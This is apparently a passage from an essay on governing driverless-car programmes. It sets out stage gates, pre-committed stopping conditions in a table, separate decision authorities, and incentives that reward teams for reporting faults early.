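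Stage gates are meetings between the phases of a programme where managers decide whether to fund the next phase, send the work back or end the programme. If nobody has ever refused to let work continue at a gate, it only serves to review progress. The record of each meeting shows what the team had delivered and who agreed to continue, which is useful if someone later asks why the programme wasn't stopped.

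Fixed deadlines are a poor fit for machine-learning projects. Many of RAND's interviewees complained about short development cycles, and ITPro quotes the report's remark that early work with data has an "unpredictable duration". RAND recommends that leaders commit each team to a specific problem for at least a year. This needn't conflict with firm gates if each gate depends on evidence rather than a date, and a spending limit forces a decision if the evidence never arrives.

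### Deciding in advance

People find it easier to say what would change their minds before they have the bad news. A sponsor should therefore write down its stopping conditions at the start, with a separate authority for each of the three decisions. For a driverless programme with the costs above, they might look like this:

| Decision | Stopping condition | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
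| Deploy this version | The developer can't show that late detections are below 7 in a million | The version carries no passengers | A safety board that the launch team can't overrule |
| Continue development | Three releases in a row fail to improve on routes the engineers haven't seen | Work on this design ends | Senior engineers from outside the programme |
| Keep funding | An outside estimate puts p below 13%, or spending reaches $6 billion without a driverless service | No new money, except to close or sell the programme safely | The parent company's directors |

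The thresholds are partly guesses, and a rigid rule could end a programme a few months before it succeeds. The directors should be able to override their own condition, but stopping should be the default. Anyone who wants to continue should have to explain in writing what has changed since the directors set the condition, and name a new limit. Without a new limit, a programme can continue for a decade while its supporters keep predicting success within a year.

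Outside investors can write such conditions into a contract, as Uber did when it tied its investment in Rivian to progress in automated driving. A parent company has to impose them on itself, which is harder when the chief executive has promised the product in public. An adviser whose fee and career don't depend on the programme should estimate p, and the directors should see that estimate before the team presents.

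The directors should never release a version that the safety board has refused, however high p is. The safety board shouldn't decide whether the programme gets more money. If everyone could lose their jobs over a single failed test, engineers would have a reason to choose easier tests and to leave the man with the shoelace out of the count. The directors still need to know about failed tests, because failures change p. But they should look at the trend over several releases, and treat a team that finds its own faults early as a better investment than one that reports none.
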